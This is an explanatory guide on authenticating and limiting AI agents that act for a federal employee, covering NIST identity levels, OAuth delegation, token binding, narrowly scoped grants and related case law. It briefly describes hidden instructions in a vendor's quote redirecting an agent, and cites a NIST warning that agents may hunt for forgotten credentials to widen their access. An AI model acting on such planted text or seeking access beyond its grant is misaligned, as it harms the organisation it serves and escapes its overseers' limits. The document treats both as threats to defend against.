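A fake website can defeat ordinary two-factor login. Dana types her password and a six-digit code into a page that looks like her agency's, and the attacker's software enters both on the real site within seconds. In a phishing-resistant login, her device signs a challenge with a private key, and the signature is tied to the site or connection she is actually using. The real site will reject any signature the fake site obtains, even if Dana never notices the wrong address. Passkeys, which phones and laptops now offer in place of passwords, work this way. The new edition accepts passkeys that synchronize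 across a person's devices, but these can't meet AAL3 because synchronizing copies the key.

Federal employees usually log in with a Personal Identity Verification (PIV) card. Its chip holds a private key that the employee unlocks with a PIN, so the card provides two authentication factors and resists phishing. PIV has its own binding standard, FIPS 201, which adds rules for issuing and managing the cards. Agencies also investigate the backgrounds of people who receive them. Temoshok and colleagues mention that such an investigation could replace checking someone's documents against official sources.

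Account recovery can undo all this. If Dana loses her card, the agency has to let her back in without it, and an impostor can pretend to be Dana and claim to have lost it too. If the help desk resets access for any caller who sounds right and knows an employee number, an impostor could take over Dana's account by phone, and voice cloning makes that easier. The authentication volume of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets recovery rules according to both the IAL and the AAL, and covers notifying the account holder. Dana's agency could also require her to appear in person, and block new grants from her account for a day after any recovery. These measures would be inconvenient, but the delay would give the real Dana time to read the notice.

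### Passing a login on to another system

The agency's central login service can check Dana's card and send the purchasing system a signed statement, called an assertion, that Dana has logged in. The purchasing system then doesn't have to read the card itself. This arrangement is called federation, and it also works between organizations.

At FAL1, the receiving system must be able to detect forged assertions. FAL2 adds protection against injection, in which an attacker inserts an assertion into a login where it doesn't belong. FAL3 also protects against a compromise of the login service, which would otherwise let an attacker pose as any employee whose logins it handles, no matter how secure the employee's card is.

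### Choosing levels for two grants

An agency chooses levels based on how much harm an intruder could do. Under the process Temoshok and colleagues set out, the agency first describes the online service and groups users by what they can do there. For each group, it then rates the harm an intruder could do by getting in as a member of that group. The rating must cover at least the agency's mission, its reputation, unauthorized access to information, financial loss, and safety. Low harm leads to level 1 on each scale, moderate harm to level 2, and high harm to level 3, except that high harm allows either FAL2 or FAL3.

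The impact levels have the same names as in the FIPS 199 security categorization, but the two assessments can give different results. A payment system may be moderate as a whole, while guests who make a single payment without an account need much weaker checks. The mapping from impact levels to assurance levels also has exceptions. For example, a low-impact service that shows people their personal information still needs AAL2.

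The agency then considers the harm the checks themselves might do, such as locking out legitimate users. It can adjust a level or replace a control, but must record its reasons in a Digital Identity Acceptance Statement. After launch, it keeps measuring how well the checks work.

The agency has to rate Dana's login by the most harmful grant that a purchasing officer's account can create, not by her $7,000 errand, because an impostor would set their own terms. Suppose officers can let an agent spend up to $10,000, only with vendors already on file, and can't let it change bank details. The financial loss would be limited, but an intruder could commit fraud directly and read vendors' confidential prices. Temoshok and colleagues list both abilities as typical of users who need IAL2, so a moderate rating is reasonable.

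A riskier case is a system administrator at the same agency who lets an agent install updates over a weekend on the servers that hold personnel records. An impostor who gave an agent that access while posing as the administrator could copy or destroy thousands of files.

| Scale | Dana's grant | The administrator's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Identity proofing | IAL2. An impostor could commit fraud and see confidential prices, but the agency limits how much anyone can delegate. | IAL3. The account gives access to large sets of sensitive records, so the agency should have met its owner. |
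| Login | AAL2, using the phishing-resistant option. Her PIV card already provides it. | AAL3. A stolen login could lead to a major breach. |
| Federation | FAL2. The purchasing system must reject an assertion taken from another login. | FAL3. The servers should also check a key that the administrator holds, in case someone has compromised the central login service. |

Whether these levels are adequate depends on the limits on delegation. If purchasing officers could also authorize an agent to add vendors, an impostor could send money anywhere, and IAL2 and AAL2 would seem too weak. The agency could require a stronger login for that authorization and keep the current levels for small renewals. NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines (Temoshok et al.) allow an organization to divide a service in this way.

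### Logging in again to create a grant

Suppose Dana logs in with her card at 9 a.m. and creates the grant at 3 p.m. The login is good evidence of who was at the computer at 9 a.m. By 3 p.m., a colleague may have sat down at her unlocked laptop, or malware may have copied the session cookie, the data her browser uses to show that it has already logged in. An agent working in her browser could also open the delegation page and create a grant for itself, because its request to the purchasing system would come from a valid session.

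The system should therefore make Dana authenticate again when she creates the grant, with its terms on the screen. OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard, supports this. A service can set the maximum age of the login it will accept, and the login service reports when the person last authenticated. If the maximum is 300 seconds and Dana logged in at nine o'clock, she must log in again to create a grant at three.

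Requiring a new login helps only if a person has to do something to complete it. A PIV card left in its reader may authenticate a second request without another PIN entry, so the system should require one. Phone prompts are also a weak check. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes attackers who send repeated login prompts until the victim approves one without thinking.

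ATARC's *Securing the Agentic State* (2026), a paper by a working group of federal and industry identity specialists writing in a personal capacity, goes further and proposes verifying identity at every significant action. An agent can do this because software can authenticate thousands of times a day. The paper estimates that 1,000 agents would generate 7.4 million authentications a day, or 7,400 each. Dana couldn't take part in every one of those, but if they all depend on one login by one person, a few extra seconds for that login are a small burden.

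Even a fresh AAL3 login does not show that Dana understood the terms or that nobody deceived her. A caller posing as a vendor could talk her into creating a genuine grant for a fraudulent renewal.

### What the guidelines leave out

NIST wrote the guidelines for people. In the base volume, "'person' refers only to natural persons", and the proofing volume excludes "non-person entities, organizations, or things". Temoshok and colleagues also state that the guidelines "do not explicitly address" several subjects, including "machine-to-machine authentication" and "access to Application Programming Interfaces (APIs) on behalf of subjects". An API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another, so the second subject includes what Dana's agent does when it places an order.

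Under the exclusion, SP 800-63-4 covers Dana's login when she creates the grant, but it neither forbids the requests her agent sends afterward nor assigns them an assurance level. An agency therefore shouldn't describe its agents as "AAL2" just because their users logged in at AAL2. The base volume uses the phrase "agent operating on their behalf" in its account of digital wallets, where it means software that presents a person's identity information to a service.

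SP 800-53, the binding catalog, goes a little further in control IA-2, which requires an agency to identify each user and "associate that unique identification with processes acting on behalf of those users" (quoted in *Mapping of SP800-53 IA to SP 800-63*, a federal table that matches the two documents). Dana's agency therefore already has to connect the agent to Dana, but NIST hasn't defined levels for how strong that connection should be.

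The planned project that Booth and colleagues described in February 2026 might fill this gap. They proposed applying SP 800-63-4 to agents and linking each agent to a specific user, and asked the public how to bind the two identities. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. By November, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence had published a summary of the comments, but its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the work as soliciting comments, so an agency that needs a rule for agents today has to write its own.

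### Employees and consumers

Dana's agency vetted her before issuing her PIV card, so it knew a great deal about her before she used an agent. It can take the card back when she leaves, decide which agents run on its network, and register each agent to an employee.

An online shop may know only a consumer's email address and payment card, and the customer's agent may come from a company the shop has never dealt with. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that businesses may struggle to distinguish such an agent from a human, especially if the customer has given it a password. Stronger login rules have a limited effect on password sharing. Temoshok and colleagues designed the authentication levels to protect against theft, and they note that few technical controls can stop people from sharing credentials willingly.

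Shops have tools for detecting automated visitors. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, the Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, told NIST that existing systems mainly block automation and were not built to validate trusted agents. A shop may therefore turn away an agent that identifies itself and admit one that poses as its owner, which gives honest developers a reason to hide their agents.

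The FIDO Alliance, the standards body behind passkeys, is looking at ways to give agents authenticators bound to their users' identities. NIST describes that work as in its early phases. Booth and colleagues limited their own project to agents inside organizations and left public-facing agents for possible later work. Starting inside organizations makes sense because an employer controls both ends of the connection, but it leaves consumers without federal guidance as shopping agents spread.

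Dana's two vendors are in the same position as the shop. They didn't check her identity themselves, and her agency's central login doesn't establish it for them unless they have agreed to accept its assertions.

### Must every agent lead back to a named person?

If every agent had to carry its user's verified identity, a service could attach a legal name to everything the agent did. That would include looking up an illness or comparing divorce lawyers, which people can now often do without giving their names. Providers would also have to collect more passports and face scans, which thieves could steal. People without the right documents, a recent phone or a face that the software recognizes could lose access to agents.

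NIST accepts much of this for people's own accounts. Temoshok and colleagues allow anonymous or pseudonymous accounts where a service doesn't need to know who someone is, and require organizations to assess both privacy and barriers to access before choosing a level. For people who can't meet the normal requirements, NIST allows the use of trusted referees, who are trained staff able to judge unusual cases such as a recent change of name. Applicants can also bring someone to vouch for them, which may help people who are homeless. These alternatives require staff and money, and an agency that offers only an automated website will still shut people out.

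Selective disclosure answers part of the privacy objection. It lets someone prove one fact from a digital credential without showing the rest. In SD-JWT, one of the formats that SpruceID supports, the issuer takes each fact, adds a random number $r_i$ and computes a digest, a short code that doesn't reveal the fact:

$$d_i = H(r_i,\ \text{name}_i,\ \text{value}_i)$$

The issuer then signs the list of digests. To prove one fact, the holder sends the signed list, that fact and its random number. The receiving service recomputes the digest and looks for it in the list. The random numbers prevent the service from discovering a hidden birthday by trying every date.

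With such a credential, Dana could show a vendor that she works for the agency and may buy software, without revealing her name or date of birth. She would hold it in a digital wallet, which the 2025 edition of the guidelines now covers. Mobile driver's licenses use a different format for similar purposes. But two vendors that shared records could recognize the same signed list, so the issuer would have to give her several versions to keep them from linking her purchases. Vendors also need a way to check that a credential is still valid without telling the issuer where she is shopping. SpruceID recommends published status lists for this. The company has a commercial interest because it sells this kind of technology, but the method works regardless of who sells it. People who have no phone, or no license to store on it, can't use this kind of credential.

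When an agent is used for work, naming the organization as the principal solves more of the problem. SpruceID would trace an agent's authority back to "a legal person, an organization or a human", so a vendor could deal with the agency without learning Dana's name. The vendor mostly wants to know who will pay, and the agency will still be there if Dana changes jobs. But NIST's identity levels don't cover organizations, so the vendor would need other evidence, such as a contract or an official register. The agency would still have to record internally that Dana created the grant, so that someone could be held accountable for it.

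The objection is convincing against a rule that applies to every agent. A gym, for example, only needs to know that the same member is booking each time, so it has no good reason to ask that member's agent for a passport. The objection is much weaker against a rule that applies only to agents that can spend public money or open other people's files.

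## Deciding whose authority the agent uses and issuing its credentials

After Dana has logged in and approved the terms, her agency still has to decide in whose name the agent will place the orders. The agent can act as Dana, through her login, which is impersonation. It can act for Dana while logged in as itself, which is delegation. Or it can use authority that the agency gives it directly, without acting for a particular employee. This choice affects what the agent can access and what anyone can find out afterward.

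### One order, three log entries

Suppose the agent orders the first renewal, for $3,800, at 2:12 p.m. The purchasing system's log would contain one of these entries:

| Whose authority | Log entry |
|---|---|
| Dana's, by impersonation | 2:12 p.m. User: Dana. Created order 4471, $3,800. |
| Dana's, by delegation | 2:12 p.m. User: Dana. Acting for her: renewal agent 07, under grant 318. Created order 4471, $3,800. |
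| The agency's | 2:12 p.m. User: renewal agent 07. Role: subscription renewals. Created order 4471, $3,800. |

If order 4471 turns out to be for the wrong product, an investigator who reads the first entry will go to Dana, but the entry would look the same if her agent or a thief with her password had placed the order. The second entry identifies Dana, her agent, and the grant the agent was using. The third identifies the agent but no person, so it helps only if someone has recorded who is responsible for renewal agent 07.

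OAuth, the standard that most online services use to let one program reach another on a person's behalf, has an extension called token exchange that supports both impersonation and delegation. An impersonation token names only Dana, in a field called the subject, while a delegation token also names the agent, in a second field called the actor. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), voluntary guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends including both fields in tokens and preferring delegation to impersonation "for anything beyond simple tool-like operations".

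Delegation also makes it possible to limit the agent separately from its user. Let $D$ be everything Dana may do, $A$ everything the agency lets this agent do for anybody, and $G$ what Dana's grant covers. The agent should be able to do only what is in all of them:

$$\text{allowed} = D \cap A \cap G$$

Dana may be allowed to approve invoices, but if $A$ omits that permission, her agent can't approve one even if she mistakenly includes the permission in the grant. Letting the agent use any permission in either $D$ or $A$ would recreate the confused deputy at Tymshare. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore wants organizations to keep an agent's own rights separate from the rights it exercises for someone else.

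Direct authority from the agency suits work that no particular person has requested. For example, an agent might check every night for subscriptions that are about to expire. If that job ran under an employee's account, it would stop when the employee left. But if staff can also put questions to the same agent, it may answer from records that the person asking has no right to open. Booth and colleagues raise a harder version of this problem, in which an agent combines data from several sources and the result is more sensitive than any of them. An agent that normally works under its own authority should probably switch to a person's delegated authority whenever that person gives it a request.

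Impersonation is the hardest option to justify, but it is sometimes acceptable. Some older systems accept only employees' accounts, and if Dana watches an assistant reformat a document on her screen, a record that she edited it is accurate enough. Delegation is the right choice for her renewals because they involve public money and up to 48 hours of unattended work, and the agency can change its own purchasing system to accept an agent's login.

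### Handing an agent a password

People often give an agent their password without thinking of this as a choice to let it impersonate them. NIST's August post on bad practices describes this as common for both personal and work accounts, and calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts".

A password covers everything the account can do, and it keeps working after the task is finished. To cut off the agent, the owner has to change the password, which also cuts off every other program that uses it. In the meantime, the agent may have copied it into a file or a log, where NIST says people often leave keys and tokens unprotected. Some agents can also request a password partway through a task. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools, has a feature called elicitation that lets an agent's tools request missing information from the user. It is useful for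 questions like "Which of these two plans did you mean?", but the protocol's documentation warns against using it for sensitive information.

Dana can't give away the private key on her PIV card, because it never leaves the chip. But she could log in and let the agent work in her browser, or run it under her user account on her laptop, and the log entry would be the same as if she had shared a password. NIST also considers it bad practice to run an agent under a local user account, because the agent inherits access to all the user's files and programs. Many developers like working this way, and NIST expects them to continue, so it advises them to put the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files and connections it can access.

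Consumers often have no better option than sharing their password with an agent. If a shop admits agents only through the customer's login, the customer has to share it or do the shopping themselves. NIST concludes that password sharing will keep spreading unless the secure method is also easy to use.

### Who is bound by the agent's order

The law of agency determines when one person (the agent) can commit another (the principal) to a deal. An agent has actual authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, judging by what the principal has said or done. Apparent authority depends on what outsiders see. If a company gives someone the title of purchasing manager and a desk in the purchasing office, a supplier can usually hold the company to that person's orders, even if the company has privately told them to stop buying.

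The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of the common law that US courts often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so a software agent isn't an agent in this legal sense. When Dana sends her software to a vendor's site, she, or more precisely her employer, is using a tool, whereas Maria is acting through a second person when she sends Tom to the post office.

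Two statutes from around 2000 deal with contracts made by software agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew about it at the time. The federal E-SIGN Act prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent took part in making it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

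That proviso does not settle what happens when hidden text causes an agent to exceed its limits and order, for example, a three-year plan. If the vendor planted the text, it can hardly claim to have relied on the order in good faith. If an outsider planted it and the vendor was innocent, a private company would have a weak case, because the order came from its own system, through its own account, and the vendor could not have known about a limit the company had not disclosed.

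Dana's agency would have a stronger case, because apparent authority generally doesn't bind the federal government. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), a local official told farmers that federal insurance covered their reseeded wheat. The regulations excluded it, and when the crop failed, the Supreme Court let the government refuse to pay. Anyone who deals with the government has to find out what its representative is authorized to do. An official with enough authority can still approve an unauthorized order afterward, but a vendor that sells to federal agencies has good reason to want proof of the agent's limits before it ships anything. The vendor can get that proof from a delegation token, which can refer it to a grant, but not from Dana's password.

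### When the website refuses agents

A vendor may also forbid automated buyers in its terms of use. If Dana has an account with such a vendor and tells her agent to use it, the agent has her permission but not the vendor's.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the main US case on this conflict. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop and tried to block the assistant. It sued in November 2025. The complaint alleged that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts at their direction but without identifying itself as an AI agent, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against accessing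 computers without authorization, and on its California counterpart. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising.

On March 9, 2026, district judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon, barring Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordering Perplexity to destroy the data they had collected. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) traces the decision to *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case in which Facebook users had let another company into their accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the users' permission was no longer enough once Facebook had told the company to stay out. It compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and walks into the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank can throw that person out despite the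 friend's permission. Chesney's order was due to take effect on March 17, but the Ninth Circuit put it on hold that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On August 4 the same court vacated the order. It reasoned that "the CFAA contemplates access by a person" and that Perplexity's agent is "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2026). The court therefore treated the customer as the person accessing Amazon, partly because Comet passed the screen's contents through the customer's own device. On this view, Perplexity hadn't accessed anything, so it doesn't matter whether Amazon had authorized it. The court read California's law the same way, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. The institute had filed a brief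 against Amazon's reading of both laws.

McCarthy, who had called the district court's ruling "a shockingly poor effort", welcomed the decision in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). But the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win, and they sent the case back to the district court. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) describes the holding as limited to the facts presented. An agent that ran entirely on its developer's servers and logged in from there would look more like Power Ventures.

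Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on August 18 to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. On August 31, while the request was pending, the Software & Information Industry Association filed a brief in support. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports the association's argument that the judges had overlooked evidence of how much control Perplexity had over the assistant, and had left it unclear when the company running an agent is responsible for what the agent does. The complaint is fair, because if the agent is the customer's tool, the customer may end up responsible for mistakes that only the developer could have prevented.

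So in this case a user's permission is enough under the CFAA, at least for now. The vendor can still close Dana's account or sue over its terms of use. Her agency should get the vendor's written consent to an agent that identifies itself, or have Dana renew that subscription by hand. The agent still shouldn't impersonate Dana, because the agency needs to know which of them took each action, even though a court may treat everything the agent does as Dana's act.

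### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds working examples of security systems from commercial products, plans a project to turn these choices into usable instructions. Booth and colleagues published the project's concept paper on February 5, 2026, and took comments until April 2. If the project goes ahead, it should produce a practice guide showing how NIST built an example in its laboratories.

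Much of the paper consists of questions. Should an agent's identity last for one task or stay fixed, and should it depend on particular hardware? What counts as strong authentication for an agent, and who issues, renews and cancels its keys? How can an agent prove that it may take a specific action, and how can a log tie that action to a human's approval so that nobody can alter the record later? The proposed answers mostly reuse existing standards, including OAuth, MCP and OpenID Connect. Booth and colleagues also list SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems, and Next Generation Access Control, which decides access from the attributes of users and resources.

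The project's three suggested uses are agents for everyday office work, agents that analyze security information, and agents that write and deploy software. Dana's errand is closest to the first. The project excludes systems that only look up documents to answer a question.

The roughly 600 responses came from across the industry. 1Password, which sells a password manager, argues that authentication and authorization should adapt in real time as an agent's behavior changes. This is reasonable for an agent that works for days, though security companies also have a commercial interest in selling such products. The NCCoE now takes comments on a rolling basis.

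NIST's August post drew on those comments and on talks with companies. Besides password sharing and local user accounts, it warns against credentials that last too long, overly broad access, and heavy reliance on human approval. The post describes these as decades-old mistakes that developers are repeating in their hurry to get agents working. It adds that even a tightly limited agent may search for forgotten credentials that give it more access, so an organization has to clean up its old credentials before it gives agents access to its systems.

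One reader objected in a comment that permissions limit what an agent can access, but not how it uses that access. This is true, since an agent allowed to place orders can still order the wrong product. Identity controls are therefore insufficient, though still useful.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), which Booth wrote with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy, came out on October 27. It is the sequel on principles of durable design promised in the August post. Because it is a blog post, its tenets don't bind agencies the way SP 800-53 does. In November, the demonstration was still only planned, according to Galluzzo.

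### Registering the agent

Dana's agency can't wait for the practice guide, so it has to issue the agent's credentials using what already exists. It first registers the agent, recording its name, its purpose, the model and tools it uses, and its owner. The owner should be a person, but not necessarily Dana. Suppose Luis runs the purchasing office's software. He is responsible for keeping the agent properly configured and up to date, while Dana is responsible for the errand she gives it. If Luis changes jobs, someone else has to take over the entry before he leaves, so that the agent isn't left running with nobody looking after it.

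The Coalition for Secure AI recommends registering every agent, including harmless ones. In one of its examples of what can go wrong, an unregistered helper uses engineers' own credentials to change live systems, leaving logs tied only to a shared identity.

The register also needs a rule for when a changed agent counts as a new one. The Coalition for Secure AI proposes keeping the agent's identity stable and recording each version of its code and model, so that staff can trace an action to the version that took it. For riskier work, someone signs a manifest, a file listing the approved code and version. Before the agent does anything important, other software compares what is running with the manifest and blocks the agent if they differ. This guards against an attacker who swaps in another model while the agent keeps its credentials. It would only partly work for Dana's agent, because the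 agency can check the connecting software on its own computers but has to trust the vendor that runs the model to report the version correctly.

The register won't include outside companies' agents. For those, the Coalition for Secure AI suggests checking a signed, short-lived statement with every request and granting little more than read access by default. A vendor could treat Dana's agent the same way.

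### Proving where the software runs

The agent now needs a first credential, but it can't log in to get one because it has nothing to log in with. Developers often solve this by pasting a secret key into a configuration file, but thieves search those files for keys.

The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) avoids the pasted key. It identifies a workload, meaning a running program, by facts that the program can't easily fake about itself. Booth and colleagues are considering it along with SPIRE, the software that puts it into practice. With SPIRE, Dana's agent would get its credential like this:

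1. The computer proves to a central SPIRE server which machine it is, for example with a statement signed by the cloud company that runs it.
2. The agent asks a SPIRE program on the same computer for a credential. It presents no password.
3. The SPIRE program asks the operating system what is calling it: which user account the caller runs under, where its file is, which software package it came from.
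4. If the answers match an entry in the server's records, the agent receives a certificate with its name on it and a matching private key. By default the certificate lasts an hour.

SPIFFE verifies that the right program is running in the right place, but an agent redirected by a stranger's hidden instruction in a quote would still pass every check. Copies of a program also usually share one SPIFFE name, so if Dana and a colleague both have renewals in progress, the certificate alone doesn't distinguish the two runs. The Coalition for Secure AI wants each running copy to have its own identity, which would distinguish them but create far more identities to track.

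A certificate is also hard to use across organizations, because the other organization has to trust the issuer. Requests may also pass through gateways that end one encrypted connection and start another, and the proof of identity can get lost. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, is developing Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) to carry a program's identity through chains of such gateways. NIST still calls it an emerging standard. SPIFFE is enough to start with inside one agency.

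### Tying the token to a key

The agent can use its certificate to prove who it is and get an access token for the purchasing system. Dana's grant determines what the token permits. But most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them, like the pickup code for Maria's parcel.

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an addition to OAuth from 2023, makes a copied token useless by itself. The agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. When the login service issues the token, it includes a digest of the public key $K$:

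$$t = H(K)$$

With each request, the agent sends the token, the public key and a fresh signature. The signature covers the type of request, its destination address, the time and a digest of the token. The purchasing system computes the digest of the public key, checks that it equals $t$, and then checks the signature. A thief who copies the token from a log can't produce the signature. A copy of a whole signed request works only for the same address and for a short time, and the purchasing system can reject a signature it has already seen.

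Mutual TLS also ties a token to the agent, but does so through the connection. TLS is the encryption behind secure websites, and normally only the website presents a certificate. With mutual TLS, the agent presents one too, and the token contains a digest of that certificate. The agent doesn't have to sign each request, so this is simpler for an agency that already uses SPIFFE certificates. It works poorly when a gateway sits between the agent and the purchasing system, because only the gateway receives the agent's certificate. DPoP signatures travel with the request, so they suit agents that deal with outside vendors.

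Neither method helps if an attacker controls the computer the agent runs on, because the attacker can then use the private key directly. If the key is stored in hardware that never releases it, the attacker can use it only while they control that computer. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends such hardware for agents that are both capable and able to do serious harm, including those that carry out financial operations. The case is weaker for Dana's agent because it has a spending limit of $7,000, but an agency that runs dozens of such agents would be sensible to use the hardware for all of them.

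### Ten minutes or ninety days

The shorter a token's lifetime, the less time a thief has to use it. If an agent's token is equally likely to be stolen at any moment of its life, a 10-minute token will have 5 minutes left on average, and a 90-day token will have 45 days. A script sending one request per second could make at most 600 requests with the 10-minute token and about 7.8 million with the 90-day token.

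Delay matters even more. If the token has $r$ left to run when the thief copies it, and the thief needs time $d$ before using it, the usable time is

$$u = \max(0,\ r - d)$$

Thieves often collect tokens in bulk and sort through them later. If they wait an hour before using them, $u$ is always zero for the 10-minute token and almost unchanged for the 90-day token.

A thief who uses a stolen short-lived token at once can still place a $3,800 order within seconds, and only the limits in the grant constrain that. Short-lived tokens also need constant replacement, known as rotation. If each token lasts ten minutes, the agent would need 288 of them over 48 hours, and it would have to stop if the issuing service failed for longer than ten minutes. Such an interruption hardly matters for a subscription renewal.

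The agent also needs a credential to get its next token. OAuth often uses a refresh token, which a program exchanges for new access tokens. If the refresh token lasts for months and works for anyone who has it, the 10-minute limit achieves little, because a thief can take the refresh token instead. Dana's agent can use its SPIFFE certificate in place of a refresh token, and SPIRE normally replaces that certificate halfway through its life. The agency can refuse to issue new access tokens after the 48 hours.

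The 2025 theft of Salesloft Drift tokens shows how much harm long-lasting access can do. Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It held OAuth tokens for those companies' accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records, so that it could save what it learned. Between March and June, attackers had access to the GitHub account where Salesloft, Drift's owner, stored its code. From there they got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens.

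Google's threat intelligence team found that the attackers used Drift's tokens from August 8 to at least August 18 to copy data out of Salesforce. They didn't need passwords, and two-factor login didn't stop them, because the requests appeared to Salesforce to come from Drift, an application its customers had approved. The attackers then searched the copied records for passwords and cloud keys that people had pasted into support tickets. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 104 of its tokens in the stolen data and replaced them. Google estimated that more than 700 organizations might be affected. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce canceled all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens.

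Okta, which sells login services, was also a target, but its Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved network addresses, so the stolen token failed. The address rule did roughly what DPoP or mutual TLS would do, by requiring something besides the token. Key binding might have failed at Drift if the private keys had been stored with the tokens. If the keys had been locked in hardware, the attackers would have had to keep working from inside Drift's systems, where Salesloft would have had a better chance of noticing them.

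On September 15, 2026, NIST (2026) finalized IR 8587, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, which is meant to help organizations avoid exposing tokens to attackers. The draft was addressed to federal agencies and the cloud companies that serve them. As an interagency report, IR 8587 is guidance rather than a binding standard like FIPS 200, but an agency that gives an agent a 90-day bearer token will now find it harder to claim that it was unaware of the risk.

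Short token lifetimes don't protect against forgery, because anyone who holds the signing key can make a new token whenever the last one expires and put any name in its subject and actor fields. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China obtained one of the company's signing keys, forged tokens and read the email of senior US officials. Dana's agency therefore has to guard its token service's signing key more closely than any token the service issues.

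## Writing a grant that covers one task

Binding a token to the agent's key makes a stolen copy useless, but the agent itself can still do everything the token permits. The grant Dana approved determines what that includes. If the grant allows payments without further limits, a hidden instruction in a vendor's quote could direct the agent to pay anyone.

### The OAuth flow

In OAuth's most common form, the authorization code flow, Dana would give her agent access to the purchasing system like this:

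1. Request. The agent's software opens the agency's login service in Dana's browser. The request contains the agent's registered name, the access it wants and a code challenge $c = H(v)$, which is a digest of a random secret $v$ that the software keeps to itself.
2. Login. Dana inserts her PIV card and types her PIN. The agent sees neither.
3. Consent. The login service shows her what the agent has requested, and she approves or refuses.
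4. Code. The login service sends the browser back to the agent's software with a short-lived code that works once.
5. Token. The software sends the code straight to the login service, together with $v$ and its own certificate. The login service computes $H(v)$, compares it with $c$ and returns an access token.
6. Call. The agent presents the token to the purchasing system with each request.

The code travels through the browser, where a malicious extension might copy it. An attacker can't exchange the code for a token without $v$, and the token never passes through the browser.

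Dana takes part only in the login and consent steps, so she can limit only what the consent screen shows her.

### What "payments.write" permits

Most services describe access with scopes, which in OAuth are short strings that developers define in advance. If the agent requests the scope "payments.write", the consent screen can only show Dana a request to let renewal agent 07 make payments. She can agree or give up on the errand. If she agrees, the purchasing system receives no information about which vendor she had in mind, how much she wanted to spend, why, or how many payments she intended.

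*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an operator, such as "transfer", from an operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". A scope covers the operator, but a person who delegates a task nearly always has an operation in mind.

Developers could define narrower scopes, such as one for payments under $4,000. But an agency with 200 vendors, 40 price bands, 10 purposes and a choice of one to five payments would need 400,000 of them to cover every combination. A better approach is to let each grant carry its own values. Dana's grant can set eight kinds of limit:

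| Kind of limit | Dana's limit | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Create an order | The agent could add a vendor or approve its own order. |
| Resource | The purchasing system | Another service might accept the same token. |
| Argument values | Two vendors, one named product from each, 12 months, at most $4,000 an order | The agent could order a three-year plan. |
| Total budget | $7,000 | Two orders could come to $8,000. |
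| Number of uses | One order per vendor | The agent could renew the same subscription twice. |
| Time | 48 hours | The grant would still work next year. |
| Purpose | Renewing what the agency already has | The agent could start a new subscription. |
| Onward delegation | None | The agent could give its permission to another agent. |

The product limit blocks the $3,900 order for the wrong product, which meets the limits on vendor, price and time. Purpose is the hardest of the eight limits to enforce, because software can't observe why an agent does something. The purchasing system can instead check indirect evidence of purpose, such as whether the agency already has this subscription and whether it expires soon.

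### Dana's grant as a record

Two OAuth extensions let the agent request these limits. Resource indicators (RFC 8707), from 2020, name the service that the token is for. Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), from 2023, add a structured record called `authorization_details`. With invented vendor numbers and product codes, the relevant part of the request might look like this:

```
resource = urn:example:purchasing

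authorization_details = [{
  "type": "subscription_renewal",
  "locations": ["urn:example:purchasing"],
  "actions": ["create_order"],
  "items": [
    {"vendor": "V-1042", "product": "DIAGRAM-25", "months": 12},
    {"vendor": "V-2210", "product": "SURVEY-10", "months": 12}
  ],
  "currency": "USD",
  "max_per_order": "4000.00",
  "max_total": "7000.00",
  "max_orders_per_vendor": 1,
  "expires": "2026-12-03T15:00:00-05:00",
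  "purpose": "renew existing subscriptions",
  "may_delegate": false
}]
```

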